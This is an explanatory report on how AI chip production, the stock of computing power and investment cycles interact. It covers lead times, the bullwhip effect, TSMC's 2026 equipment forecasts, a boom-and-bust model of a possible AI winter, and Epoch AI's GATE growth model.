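# Models That Join Chip Supply, Computing Power and Investment Cycles

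## How chips, computing power and money depend on one another

The growth of artificial intelligence (AI) depends on three quantities that move together: how many advanced chips the world's factories can make, how much computing power those chips provide, and how much money companies and their lenders spend on them. The computing power that trains and runs AI models, which engineers call "compute", comes from AI chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own. Leaders of most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, attributes the shortage to a production process with many dependent steps, which grows only as fast as the slowest of them.

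Researchers build models of this system to estimate how much compute will exist in two years, what the loss of one factory would do, and whether AI development would slow if lenders lost confidence.

### From a design to a powered data centre

An AI chip begins as a list of requirements. Engineers turn the list into an abstract model of the circuit and then, with specialised software, into a blueprint of its physical layout. They draw the layout for one manufacturing process, so moving a finished design to another manufacturer is hard. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*.

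The blueprint then goes to a fabrication plant, or "fab". For nearly all leading AI chips, the fab belongs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The central step is lithography. Machines coat a silicon disc with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and chemicals etch away the material underneath. The fab repeats this with new masks and materials, over hundreds of steps, until the disc, now called a logic wafer, carries dozens of processors. Wafers also take longer to process than they used to. SEMI's *From Latency to Reaction*, an analysis from the chip industry's trade association, puts the increase at 14.8 percent a year since 2020, which doubles processing time in five years. As a result, a fab with the same tools produces fewer wafers.

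The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A fab waits about 12 to 18 months for ASML's equipment, and chips from a new production line reach shops more than a year after the machine is delivered, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. ASML can raise its output only gradually. In April 2026, it planned to make at least 60 standard EUV machines that year and to have capacity for at least 80 in 2027, according to its *Transcript investor call Q1 2026* (2026).

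SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. The market research firm TrendForce (2024) estimates that HBM takes more than two quarters to make, from the first wafer to final packaging. Buyers therefore have to commit early, and by March 2024 they had placed most of that year's orders. They could not cancel these orders unless the memory failed its tests.

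TSMC joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Its process, CoWoS, mounts both on a shared base that carries signals between them. Epoch AI estimates that testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and that packaging, assembly and final tests then take about eight weeks. It assumes ten weeks from finished logic wafer to sold chip, within a range of eight to fourteen. Packaging cannot start until the memory arrives, so a memory shortage leaves working processors unused.

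Finished chips go into servers, which go into racks in data centres. Large AI data centres take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to Epoch AI figures in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), but the AI company xAI built the first phase of its Colossus site in only 122 days. Supplying electricity is harder to speed up. In the United States, connecting a large site to the grid took 12 to 18 months in 2022 and now takes four years or more, according to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center*. Where the grid itself needs extending, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that planning, permits and construction take 5 to 15 years.

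These lead times (the time between ordering something and being able to use it) differ so much because some involve using existing capacity and others involve adding more. An existing factory can produce another batch of chips in months, but a new factory takes years. In remarks published by SemiWiki, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. Over a few months, existing capacity therefore determines how many chips the world gets, almost regardless of what buyers will pay.

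### Counting compute: units, stock and flow

A count of chips says little about compute, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the main public database of this kind, is:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

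"Operations" here means arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that AI companies now use widely. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The H100-equivalent is based on chip specifications, but real performance also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. These matter more as AI systems spend their time on long tasks with many steps. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run such AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. At least for that use, the H100-equivalent substantially understated the growth. The underlying sales figures are also estimates, and most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals span about a factor of two.

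Chips delivered during a year are a flow. The compute stock is everything in working order at a given moment, measured by its total processing capacity. One year's change in the stock is simple bookkeeping:

stock at year's end = stock at year's start + deliveries − retirements

The total stock of AI compute and the amount installed each year can grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock tripled in 2025, while 2.7 times as much compute was installed that year as in 2024. Because the stock tripled, the compute added during the year was twice the opening stock, so about two thirds of all AI compute at the end of 2025 was less than a year old.

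Round numbers illustrate how a shock to chip deliveries would affect the stock of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put that stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If it had tripled to 15 million over the previous year, deliveries that year came to 10 million. If deliveries then grow 2.5-fold, the yearly rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024, the stock reaches 40 million after another year, 2.7 times its starting size. If deliveries stay at 10 million, it reaches 25 million, or 1.7 times. If deliveries stop altogether, the existing chips keep running, and the stock stops growing and shrinks slowly from 15 million as chips fail.

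Delivered compute also differs slightly from usable compute. Epoch AI's sales data are meant to count chips that are ready for installation, whether or not a data centre has switched them on, and do not subtract retired chips. An electricity shortage therefore might not show up in the sales figures for some time.

### What drives the growth and what holds it back

Investment in compute forms a reinforcing loop. A company buys compute, uses it to train better models and serve more customers, and earns revenue. That revenue, and the expectation of more, funds the next round of investment. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate. Hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, do much of the buying. Capital spending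 (money spent on long-lived assets) by five technology companies now exceeds the world's investment in oil and gas production, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026).

Each step in this loop takes time, so companies pay for chips and buildings before they know what the resulting models will earn. They therefore have to base their investment on forecasts. Investment can run well ahead of revenue while forecasts are rising, and it can drop when they fall.

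Several forces counteract the loop, most immediately price. When orders exceed what factories can make, extra money raises the price of scarce parts before it raises output. In 2025 demand from AI pushed up the cost of memory for phones, cars and games consoles as well. Economists call the extra expense of expanding quickly an adjustment cost, and it gives companies a reason to spread out their purchases. But technical progress has doubled computation per dollar roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, so a buyer can pay more for each chip and still get cheaper compute.

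Lead times are a second brake, and they lengthen as the sums grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* sets out what an AI company has to wait for at each scale of investment:

| Investment in compute | Main thing to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of purchased chips | About half a year |
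| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Major upgrade of an existing fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

According to the essay, investors facing uncertain returns will expand perhaps tenfold, see what the new models earn, and then decide again, rather than commit to a thousandfold expansion at once. If each tenfold step adds about a year to the lead time, these decisions come further and further apart. When Epoch AI wrote, OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay this to about 2035.

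The forecast's weak point is its assumption that investors wait for results, and so far they have not waited much. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year, faster than the forecast's starting rate. The world's quarterly additions of compute may have slowed slightly since 2024, but the change is too small to distinguish from chance. Long lead times also mean that mistaken expectations are corrected years late, whether or not investors are patient. TSMC says in a statement on SemiWiki that it now works with customers at least two to three years ahead. Capacity that opens in 2028 or 2029 therefore reflects what people expect in 2026.

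Depreciation, the loss of an asset's value with age, is a third brake. AI chips usually become outdated before they break. Epoch AI found that developers stopped using a leading chip for frontier models a median of 3.9 years after its release, though such chips stay in use for other work longer. Retirements have little effect while the stock of chips is tripling every year, but they matter a great deal once growth stops. If chips last four years, an owner must replace a quarter of its stock every year to keep it constant, and must pay for the replacements from revenue that is no longer growing.

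The last brake is the limit on borrowing. A company that has spent its profits must persuade shareholders or lenders to pay for the rest, and they have refused before. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Credit is less steady than the other brakes. High memory prices ease when orders fall, but lenders tend to pull back when revenue disappoints, which deepens the downturn.

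### Three kinds of disruption

Disruption here means that growth in usable compute falls far enough below its trend to delay AI development. A bad quarter for a chipmaker does not count, nor does a stock market crash that doesn't stop construction. Disruption can happen in three ways.

Growth slows if one input expands less quickly than the rest, because its shortage then limits total output and adding more of the other inputs does not help. Electricity could plausibly be that input. The IEA analysed planned data centres site by site and estimated that grid limits could delay about 20 percent of the capacity that companies intend to build by 2030. In this case chips keep arriving, but some sit unused until power is available.

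A war, an earthquake or an export ban could suddenly halt a factory or supplier that nobody can replace quickly. Deliveries would continue for a while, because wafers already past fabrication would keep becoming finished chips for about ten weeks and warehouses hold some stock. After that, deliveries could fall close to zero, and new fabs would take years to restore them.

**When finance is withdrawn**, factories and power lines remain intact, but nobody will pay for what they could produce. This happened to the US telecommunications industry around 2000. Its listed companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002 (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). Demand for digital communication kept growing, and the fibre cables from the boom later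 carried the internet's traffic. Marciniak notes two differences between that boom and the current one in AI. Fibre lasts for a long time and AI chips do not, so a pause of several years would leave less of value behind. But profitable companies with large cash flows pay for much of today's building, whereas indebted newcomers built many of the telecoms networks.

An observer could use prices to help tell a stop in chip supply from a withdrawal of finance. When supply stops, existing chips become more valuable and the cost of renting compute should rise. When lenders and investors withdraw, chipmakers lose orders and prices should fall, which lets the remaining buyers expand cheaply. A stop in supply can also cause a withdrawal of finance, because a developer who has borrowed to build a data centre and cannot get chips for it has no revenue to repay the loan.

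### What a joint model has to contain

To follow a shock all the way round the loop, a model needs at least:

- a production side, in which the scarcest of logic wafers, memory, packaging and power limits output, and in which new capacity arrives only after a delay;
- a compute stock that grows with deliveries and shrinks with retirements;
- a rule for investment that depends on revenue, expectations and the willingness of lenders;
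- a link from compute to better AI and from better AI to revenue.

Prices have to connect the first item with the third, since they determine how much compute a given sum of money buys.

Most models treat only one or two of the three parts (chips, compute and money) in detail and assume the rest. Epoch AI's data on chip components cover wafers, memory and packaging quarter by quarter, but leave out servers, cooling and power, and contain no rule for what investors will do next. GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, calculates how much investment would be worthwhile, but the institute's own researchers note that it does not represent successive construction delays very explicitly. The IEA's estimate of grid delays starts from data centres that companies have already planned.

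Simplifications of this sort are reasonable when the question is narrow, but they limit which disruptions a model can produce. If investment follows a fixed upward path, the model cannot show investors withdrawing their money, however likely that may be. If money turns into chips without delay, the modelled loss from a destroyed factory is only the price of a new one, although the main loss would be the years it takes to build.

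## Models of the chip cycle: late capacity and overinvestment

Chip sales have swung between boom and bust for decades. Several models explain the swings without any outside shock, starting from the long lead time of a new factory. Most of them use system dynamics, which simulates an industry as interacting stocks, flows and delays. Van Bree (1995) applied this method to the growth of the semiconductor industry in *Silicon cycles*, and later researchers used it to study single chipmakers and their customers.

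### How a building delay produces a glut

Suppose that demand for a chip grows from 100 to 150 to 225 units a year and then stays at 225. A factory takes two years to build, so each year the manufacturer has to order the capacity it will need two years later. It assumes that demand will keep growing by 50 percent a year, so it plans for 2.25 times current demand (1.5 × 1.5).

| Year | Demand | Capacity | Utilisation | Capacity ordered for two years later |
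|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 225 |
| 2 | 150 | 150 | 100% | 337.5 |
| 3 | 225 | 225 | 100% | 506 |
| 4 | 225 | 337.5 | 67% | No addition |
| 5 | 225 | 506 | 44% | No addition |

In year 3, the factories are full and every forecast so far has been right. The manufacturer discovers its mistake in year 4, when the capacity for year 5 is already half built. Demand in this example stops growing but never falls.

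The size of the glut depends on the lead time and on how far growth falls short of the forecast:

lowest utilisation = (actual yearly growth factor ÷ expected yearly growth factor)^(lead time in years)

If demand was expected to grow by a factor of 1.5 a year but does not grow at all, utilisation falls to 67 percent with a one-year lead time, 44 percent with two years and 30 percent with three. If demand instead grows by 20 percent a year, utilisation with a two-year lead time still falls to 64 percent.

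A half-empty factory costs nearly as much to run as a full one, so manufacturers cut prices to fill it and stop ordering new capacity. AI developers would welcome the cheaper compute at first, but the halt in orders leads to a shortage after demand recovers. If demand grows by 50 percent a year again from year 6, it fills the spare capacity by year 7. A manufacturer that waits for full factories before ordering will have no new capacity until year 9, and in year 8 it can meet only two thirds of demand.

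Demand swings more sharply for companies that make factory equipment. In the example, they deliver machines for 75 units of new capacity in year 3, 112.5 in year 4 and 169 in year 5, and then none. In *A Simple Model of the Economic Long Wave*, Sterman built a theory of fifty-year economic swings around a related effect called "self-ordering". Companies that make capital goods also need capital goods themselves, so when orders rise and they expand, they add to the demand they are trying to meet. Once they have caught up, this extra demand disappears. The chip industry has a shorter version of the same loop, since ASML and its suppliers must enlarge their own plants before they can equip more fabs.

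TSMC's expectations are close to those in the example. On its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in January 2026, it forecast that revenue from AI accelerators, the main processors in AI servers, would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year from 2024 to 2029. But AI accelerators brought in less than a fifth of its revenue in 2025, and it can shift some capacity between products and between generations of technology. If only AI demand stalled, utilisation would fall much less than in the example. This protection is weakening because high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from 55 percent of TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to 66 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

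White and Censlive (2016) point out in *Inventory Control Systems Model for Strategic Capacity Acquisition* that installed capacity in industry tends to follow a cyclic pattern. They apply control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that respond late, to the problem of getting extra capacity in time. Better ordering rules can help, but they can't remove the difficulty entirely because the manufacturer still has to forecast demand as far ahead as the lead time.

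Holding back is not always safe for a company either. In memory chips, booms and busts repeatedly changed which company led the market and often drove former leaders out, according to *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle*. A company that builds too little in a boom may lose its customers for good, so each company can have good reasons to build even when the industry as a whole is building too much. 张 reported in *台积电法说会* that TSMC's C.C. Wei told analysts in October 2026 that the company did not intend to leave business to others. Bezemer and Akkermans, in *Not with a bang, but with a whimper*, simulated the supply chain of a large European chipmaker using four years of its data, and also found that faster expansion helped, as did lower utilisation targets and larger stocks of finished chips. These steps are sensible for one company, but if every chipmaker took them at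 the height of a boom, the industry would enter the next downturn with even more spare capacity.

Cycles can also come from replacement. *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal* (2025) combines how fast an industry installs equipment with how long the equipment lasts. Suppose a cloud company installs 150 servers a year for two years and then keeps its stock at 300, and every server lasts four years. It buys none in years 3 and 4, then 150 again in each of years 5 and 6. In reality lifespans vary, as they do in the paper's model, which blurs the later waves. But because so much AI compute is new, a large share will become outdated at around the same time.

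### Why orders swing more than sales

The bullwhip effect is the growth of swings in orders as they pass from final customers back to suppliers. Keeping stock in proportion to sales is enough to cause it. For example, a server maker sells 100 servers a month, each with one chip, and keeps two months' worth of chips in stock. When sales rise to 110, it needs a stock of 220 instead of 200, so it orders 110 chips to cover its sales and 20 more for the stock. A 10 percent rise in sales has become a 30 percent rise in orders. If the chip supplier follows the same rule, it responds to the order for 130 chips by raising its stock from 200 to 260, so it orders 190 from the factory. The next month the server maker orders only 110 chips. The supplier now has 40 too many in stock and orders just 70. Factory orders have gone from 100 to 190 to 70, although sales rose only once, by 10 percent.

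In a shortage, customers may also order more than they need. Suppose a chipmaker can supply 80 units, its customers need 100, and it fills the same share of each order. If the customers order 100, they receive 80 percent of it. To get what they need, they order 125 next time, but now they receive only 64 percent, so they order 156. To the chipmaker, demand appears to have risen by more than half, although customers still need only 100 units. When it has enough capacity, they cancel the surplus orders.

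*When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?* (Goncalves, 2002) models how retailers inflate their orders when a supplier runs short. Building capacity quickly keeps the bubble small, because the shortage ends before orders grow very far. It also helps if retailers are slow to notice that deliveries are taking longer, since they then have less reason to inflate their orders. Neither condition holds for AI chips, because new capacity takes years and the few buyers watch supply closely.

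Some companies may be stockpiling compute. *The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle* (2026), an exploratory study of American IT investment and Irish data centres, found that the usual correlation between investment and economic output turned negative between 2021 and 2025. It describes a four-to-five-year cycle in chip investment and suggests that firms may have been building up compute as a hedge against future supply shocks. The correlation alone cannot show what the firms intended. If they were hedging, part of today's demand is precautionary and would shrink once buyers stopped fearing a shortage.

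### Past busts and the shortage of 2020–23

Worldwide chip sales, as counted by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, fell in all three of these downturns:

| Downturn | Sales before | Sales after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2001 | $204 billion | $139 billion | −32% |
| 2018 to 2019 | $469 billion | $412 billion | −12% |
| 2022 to 2023 | $574 billion | $527 billion | −8% |

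The bust of 2001 followed the internet and telecoms boom. At a National Academies meeting on semiconductors and economic growth, the economist Kenneth Flamm attributed much of the industry's movement to new technologies. Personal computers created exceptional demand for memory for about three years in the early 1990s, and the internet had a similar effect from about 1995 until demand tapered off. The models explain only part of this pattern, because a delay in building capacity accounts for why the industry overshoots when demand changes, but not for why demand changed.

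The downturn of 2018–19 looks more like a pure glut. Memory sales fell by about a third in dollars, while sales of all other chips fell by only about 2 percent. The number of memory chips sold rose slightly, so lower prices caused the drop in memory revenue.

The pandemic then produced a shortage and a glut in quick succession. Sales rose from $440 billion in 2020 to $556 billion in 2021, and carmakers stopped production lines for lack of cheap chips. The shortage lasted a long time because chipmakers could not get the tools to expand production. In late 2022, lead times were still as long as 24 to 30 months for some chipmaking tools and over 100 weeks for some chips, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). Yet total sales fell in 2023, as some buyers still waited for chips while others had too many.

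Flamm warned that most published figures for capacity utilisation were misleading because they covered the whole industry. Industry-wide averages could also mislead in 2026. In July, Wei described demand for many older kinds of chip as "not that strong", while TSMC could not make enough of the newest ones.

None of these busts stopped technical progress, and sales passed their earlier peak within a few years. But AI chips were a small part of the market in all three, so those busts are weak evidence of how deep a bust in AI chips would be.

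### TSMC's equipment forecasts in 2026

TSMC's need for chipmaking equipment nearly doubled in about six months, according to news reports in September 2026. A jump like this could come from the bullwhip effect or from real demand.

Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, gave the figure at SEMICON Taiwan, an industry conference. He said that if the forecast at the end of 2025 counts as 1, it had risen to 1.5 a quarter later and 1.9 by July. *AI需求增速30年未見！台積電設備需求半年暴增90％* (林, 2026) and *台積電：AI需求成長迅猛是30年未見 全球20座廠同時推進* (Newtalk, 2026) both report these numbers. *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로* (박, 2026) gives 1.25 for the first quarter but the same 1.9 for July. Hou added that TSMC was building nearly 20 factories at once, up from four or five in the past, and still could not meet demand.

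From January to October, the middle of TSMC's planned spending range for 2026 rose by about 15 percent, against 90 percent for the equipment forecast. In January TSMC budgeted $52–56 billion, after spending $40.9 billion in 2025. In April it expected to reach the high end of that range, according to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. It raised the budget to $60–64 billion in July, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In October it left the budget unchanged but raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* pointed out the gap between the spending plans and the equipment forecast, and suggested that the number of tools is not proportional to their cost.

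Timing may explain more of it, because equipment takes so long to arrive that much of what TSMC decided to order in mid-2026 would fall into later budgets. TSMC has not yet published a figure for 2027, but 张 cites analysts' forecasts that average $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. According to Newtalk, Hou's number also describes what TSMC would have to buy to satisfy its customers, rather than what it has bought.

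Equipment needs can also nearly double without demand for chips doubling. Suppose a manufacturer has capacity for 100 units and plans to reach 120. It needs equipment for 20 more. If it raises its target by 15 percent, to 138, it needs equipment for 38 more, which is 1.9 times as much. The reports were accurate about the forecast, but they are poor evidence that demand, orders or future capacity had doubled.

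TSMC's managers know about inflated forecasts. When an analyst asked Wei in January whether AI demand was real, he answered, "I'm also very nervous about it", and described months of talks with the cloud companies and checks of their finances. In July, he explained that every customer gives an honest but ambitious forecast, and that "all the truth together is not a truth". If several AI chip designers each expect to win the same data centre contract, the sum of their forecasts counts that data centre several times. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate. It also checks how far data centres' buildings and racks have progressed, so that its chips do not end up in storage.

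These checks should catch phantom orders and stockpiles, but they are less useful when all the customers make the same mistake. A cloud company can have a real building, racks and plenty of cash, and still be wrong about how much AI people will pay for in 2029. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but is not sure whether it will dip before then. In the worked example, a dip of that kind is enough to cause excess capacity.

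### A model of supply, demand and investment

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, produce booms and busts in a different way. Their model has no fixed building time. Instead, it lets supply (x), unmet demand (y) and investment (z) act on one another continuously. An "AI winter" is a long period in which funding for AI and interest in it collapse, as happened after the boom of the 1980s. The equations give the rate at which each quantity changes:

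supply: x′ = b·z − d·x

demand: y′ = r·y·(1 − y/u) − α·x·y

investment: z′ = α·x·y − c·z

| Term | What it represents | Values in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| b·z | Investment creates supply | b = 0.025 |
| d·x | Existing supply decays | d = 0.05 |
| r·y·(1 − y/u) | Demand recovers, but more slowly as it approaches the size of the market, u | r = 0.01, u = 100 |
| α·x·y | Supply meets demand, which uses up the demand and attracts investment | α varies |
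| c·z | Investment fades | c = 0.05 |

The parameter α sets how strongly successful sales attract new investment. The demand and investment equations each have their own α, but Roman and Bertolotti set the two equal for simplicity. This does not affect the thresholds, because the α in the demand equation only changes the units of supply and investment.

The industry cannot sustain itself if α is below 0.001. One unit of supply lasts 20 time units on average. In a completely unserved market of 100, with α at exactly 0.001, that unit attracts 0.1 units of investment per time unit, or 2 over its life. Each unit of investment also lasts 20 time units and creates half a unit of supply, so one unit of supply leads to exactly one replacement. With a lower α, it leads to less than one.

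Between 0.001 and about 0.005, supply, demand and investment settle at constant levels, perhaps after some early swings. Above about 0.005, they keep cycling. High demand attracts a lot of investment, which goes on creating supply after most of the demand has gone. Investment then fades and supply decays until demand has recovered enough to start the next boom. Mathematicians call this change from a steady state to a repeating cycle a Hopf bifurcation. The delay that drives the cycle comes from the time investment and supply take to run down.

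The full model connects several technologies in a network. Each has its own supply, demand and investment, and its market grows at a rate set by σ when demand for related technologies is high. With α at 0.001, a network of ten technologies settles down if σ is 0.001, but has irregular booms and busts if σ is 0.005. A bust becomes easier to trigger as a market grows, because the value of α at which cycles begin is inversely proportional to the market's size. If a market grows from 100 to 508, that value falls from 0.005 to 0.001. Each boom tends to be larger than the last, until demand collapses to zero.

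Roman and Bertolotti also compared networks in which all technologies have a similar number of links with networks in which a few hubs have most of the links. Hubs lower the values of α and σ at which busts begin, because a boom in one hub spreads to many technologies at once. In AI, obvious candidates for hubs include Nvidia's chips and the largest cloud platforms. However, the model's links carry demand between technologies and do not represent a supplier whose failure stops production elsewhere.

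### Does the model bear on an AI winter?

Roman and Bertolotti call a new AI winter "structurally plausible" but do not claim to predict one, and they describe their parameters as illustrative, not calibrated to a real industry. Supply lasts 20 time units in the model, so if it stands for AI chips that last four years, one time unit is about ten weeks. By this rough calculation, a full cycle just above the threshold takes about 450 time units, or 90 years, and demand can grow by no more than about 5 percent a year, far more slowly than the real compute stock has grown. Other parameter values would give faster cycles but would also move the thresholds, so nobody can yet tell which side of them the AI industry is on.

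The paper compares its results with 6.1 million trades in non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are tradable digital certificates of ownership. The simulated booms and busts resemble the number of trades over time, but the comparison is only visual. The paper includes no statistical fit or comparison with rival models, and many kinds of model can produce jagged curves. The data also end in April 2021, before the NFT market's largest boom and its collapse. AI chips need factories, which matter most in the other models of the chip cycle, whereas an NFT costs almost nothing to produce.

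The assumption that supply uses up demand is perhaps the most doubtful one for AI. Roman and Bertolotti compare demand to hunger, which a meal removes for a while, and to demand for new generations of cars and games consoles. A cloud company that has just filled its data centres may stop buying for a time. But compute can also create demand, since cheaper compute makes new uses affordable and better models attract more customers. If that effect is strong, more supply would not use up demand as the equations require. The networked version partly allows for this because its markets can grow, but they grow through demand for neighbouring technologies, not through a technology's own supply.

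The paper recommends slower investment and more diffusion between technologies, for example through open standards and shared knowledge, but its results on diffusion are mixed. In the simplest version of the model, which leaves out investment, diffusion prolongs growth. In the full version, strong diffusion (a high σ) is one of the triggers of busts. Roman and Bertolotti partly resolve this tension by recommending links that are spread evenly instead of running through a few hubs, but the best amount of diffusion remains unclear.

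The model shows only that strong investment in response to real sales can destabilise an industry by itself, even if no company lies about its orders and nothing goes wrong in its factories. To forecast the AI industry, the model would need parameters estimated from data on chips, prices and spending. It would also need to include lenders, who can amplify both the rise and the fall in a boom like this one.

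### Can contracts and prepayments dampen the cycle?

Optimists can argue that the chip industry no longer works as it did in 2001. Buyers who have to pay in advance, or who cannot cancel, as with HBM orders, have little reason to order chips they do not need. Large cloud companies also discuss their needs with TSMC years ahead, so it no longer has to guess future demand from last year's orders. If the forecasts are wrong, much of the loss falls on some of the world's richest companies rather than on a chipmaker that might go bankrupt.

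TSMC has kept some freedom to slow down as well. In July 2026 it announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, which brought the total there to $265 billion, but gave no firm schedule. Wei said the timing would depend on the market and customers. In a downturn, some of the capacity in such announcements would never be built, and TSMC would lose little by postponing it.

These arguments are convincing for phantom orders but less so for overbuilding, because a contract only determines who pays for unneeded capacity. Suppose the customers in the worked example had committed to buying 506 units in year 5. The factories would run full that year, but the customers would have 281 more chips than they needed and could go without new ones for more than a year. Orders would fall in year 6 instead, when the contracts ran out.

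Contracts may even encourage overbuilding, since a manufacturer with prepaid orders can expand with more confidence and borrow more easily. They also tend to be shorter than the life of a factory, so the manufacturer still needs new orders after they expire. Chipmakers signed long-term agreements with customers during the 2021 shortage too, and sales still fell in 2023, though by much less than in 2001.

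A supplier may also choose not to enforce a contract in a slump. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC's customers have to be successful and that TSMC does not want to squeeze them out of the market. He was talking about prices, but the same reasoning applies when a customer asks to postpone an order. TSMC would have to weigh one year's payment against decades of business, and against the risk that the customer could not pay at all.

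## GATE: investment in compute as part of economic growth

The models of the chip cycle explain why an industry builds too much, but not how much compute would be worth building. That depends on what AI will eventually produce, so estimating it requires a model of the whole economy. Epoch AI released one in March 2025, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE). In this model, investment adds compute, more compute lets AI take over tasks from human workers, and automation raises the world's output, part of which pays for more compute. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) gives the equations and a default value for each parameter.

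### From money to compute

GATE measures the compute stock by the number of arithmetic operations that all AI chips together can perform in a year. The stock grows with investment and shrinks through depreciation:

compute stock: Q′ = q·H − δ·Q

effective compute: C = Q·S

| Symbol | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Compute stock, in operations per year (Q′ is its rate of change) | – |
| q | Yearly investment in compute, valued at the price without adjustment costs | – |
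| H | Hardware efficiency: operations per year that a dollar of new chips provides | 10^18 at the start of 2025 |
| δ | Share of the stock lost each year | 0.3 |
| S | Software efficiency: what one operation achieves, compared with the start of 2025 | 1 at the start of 2025 |
| C | Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips | – |

A separate term in GATE caps the stock of compute at the point where its waste heat would warm the planet, but that point is hundreds of millions of times today's stock.

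A rise in H affects only new purchases, because better chips have to be bought, while a rise in S makes the whole stock more effective at once, because better algorithms also run on chips already installed. In his review of the model, published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub called this distinction critical and said he knew of no earlier economic model that included it.

If chip deliveries stopped, the compute stock in GATE would shrink by 30 percent in a year at the default settings, while software efficiency would rise by 70 percent. Effective compute would still grow by about a fifth (0.7 × 1.7 = 1.19). This is probably too optimistic, because software progress in GATE depends only on research spending. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model, noted that it seems to leave out the compute that researchers use for experiments.

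The depreciation rate of 30 percent comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its 18,688 graphics chips ran from 2012 to 2019 and lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. One old machine is weak evidence for a worldwide rate, and the replacement chips installed in 2017 lasted longer. Erdil and colleagues also justify the high rate by obsolescence, but an outdated chip performs as many operations as it did when new. Its market value falls, which matters to its owner and lenders, but the compute stock doesn't shrink until someone switches the chip off. At 30 percent a year, half of the stock would be gone in about two years without new deliveries, which looks fast given how long older chips stay in use.

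Hardware and software efficiency improve through research. The same equation covers both, with E standing for either H or S:

efficiency: E′/E = θ · R^λ · E^(−φ) · Λ

slowdown near the limit: Λ = log(M/E) ÷ log(M/E₀)

| Symbol | Meaning | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₀ | Efficiency at the start of 2025 | 10^18 | 1 |
| M | Highest possible efficiency | 10^23 | 10^4 |
| R | Yearly research spending | $100 billion at the start | $5 billion at the start |
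| λ | How strongly extra spending speeds up progress | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| φ | How much harder progress gets as efficiency rises | 0.0769 | 0.32 |
| θ | Constant that makes initial progress match the observed rate | 0.192 | 0.0307 |
| E′/E | Yearly improvement at the start | 27.5% | 70% |

Doubling the hardware research budget multiplies the rate of progress by only 2^0.14, or 1.10, so chips improve by about 30 percent a year instead of 27.5 percent. The term Λ starts at 1 and falls to 0 as efficiency approaches its limit.

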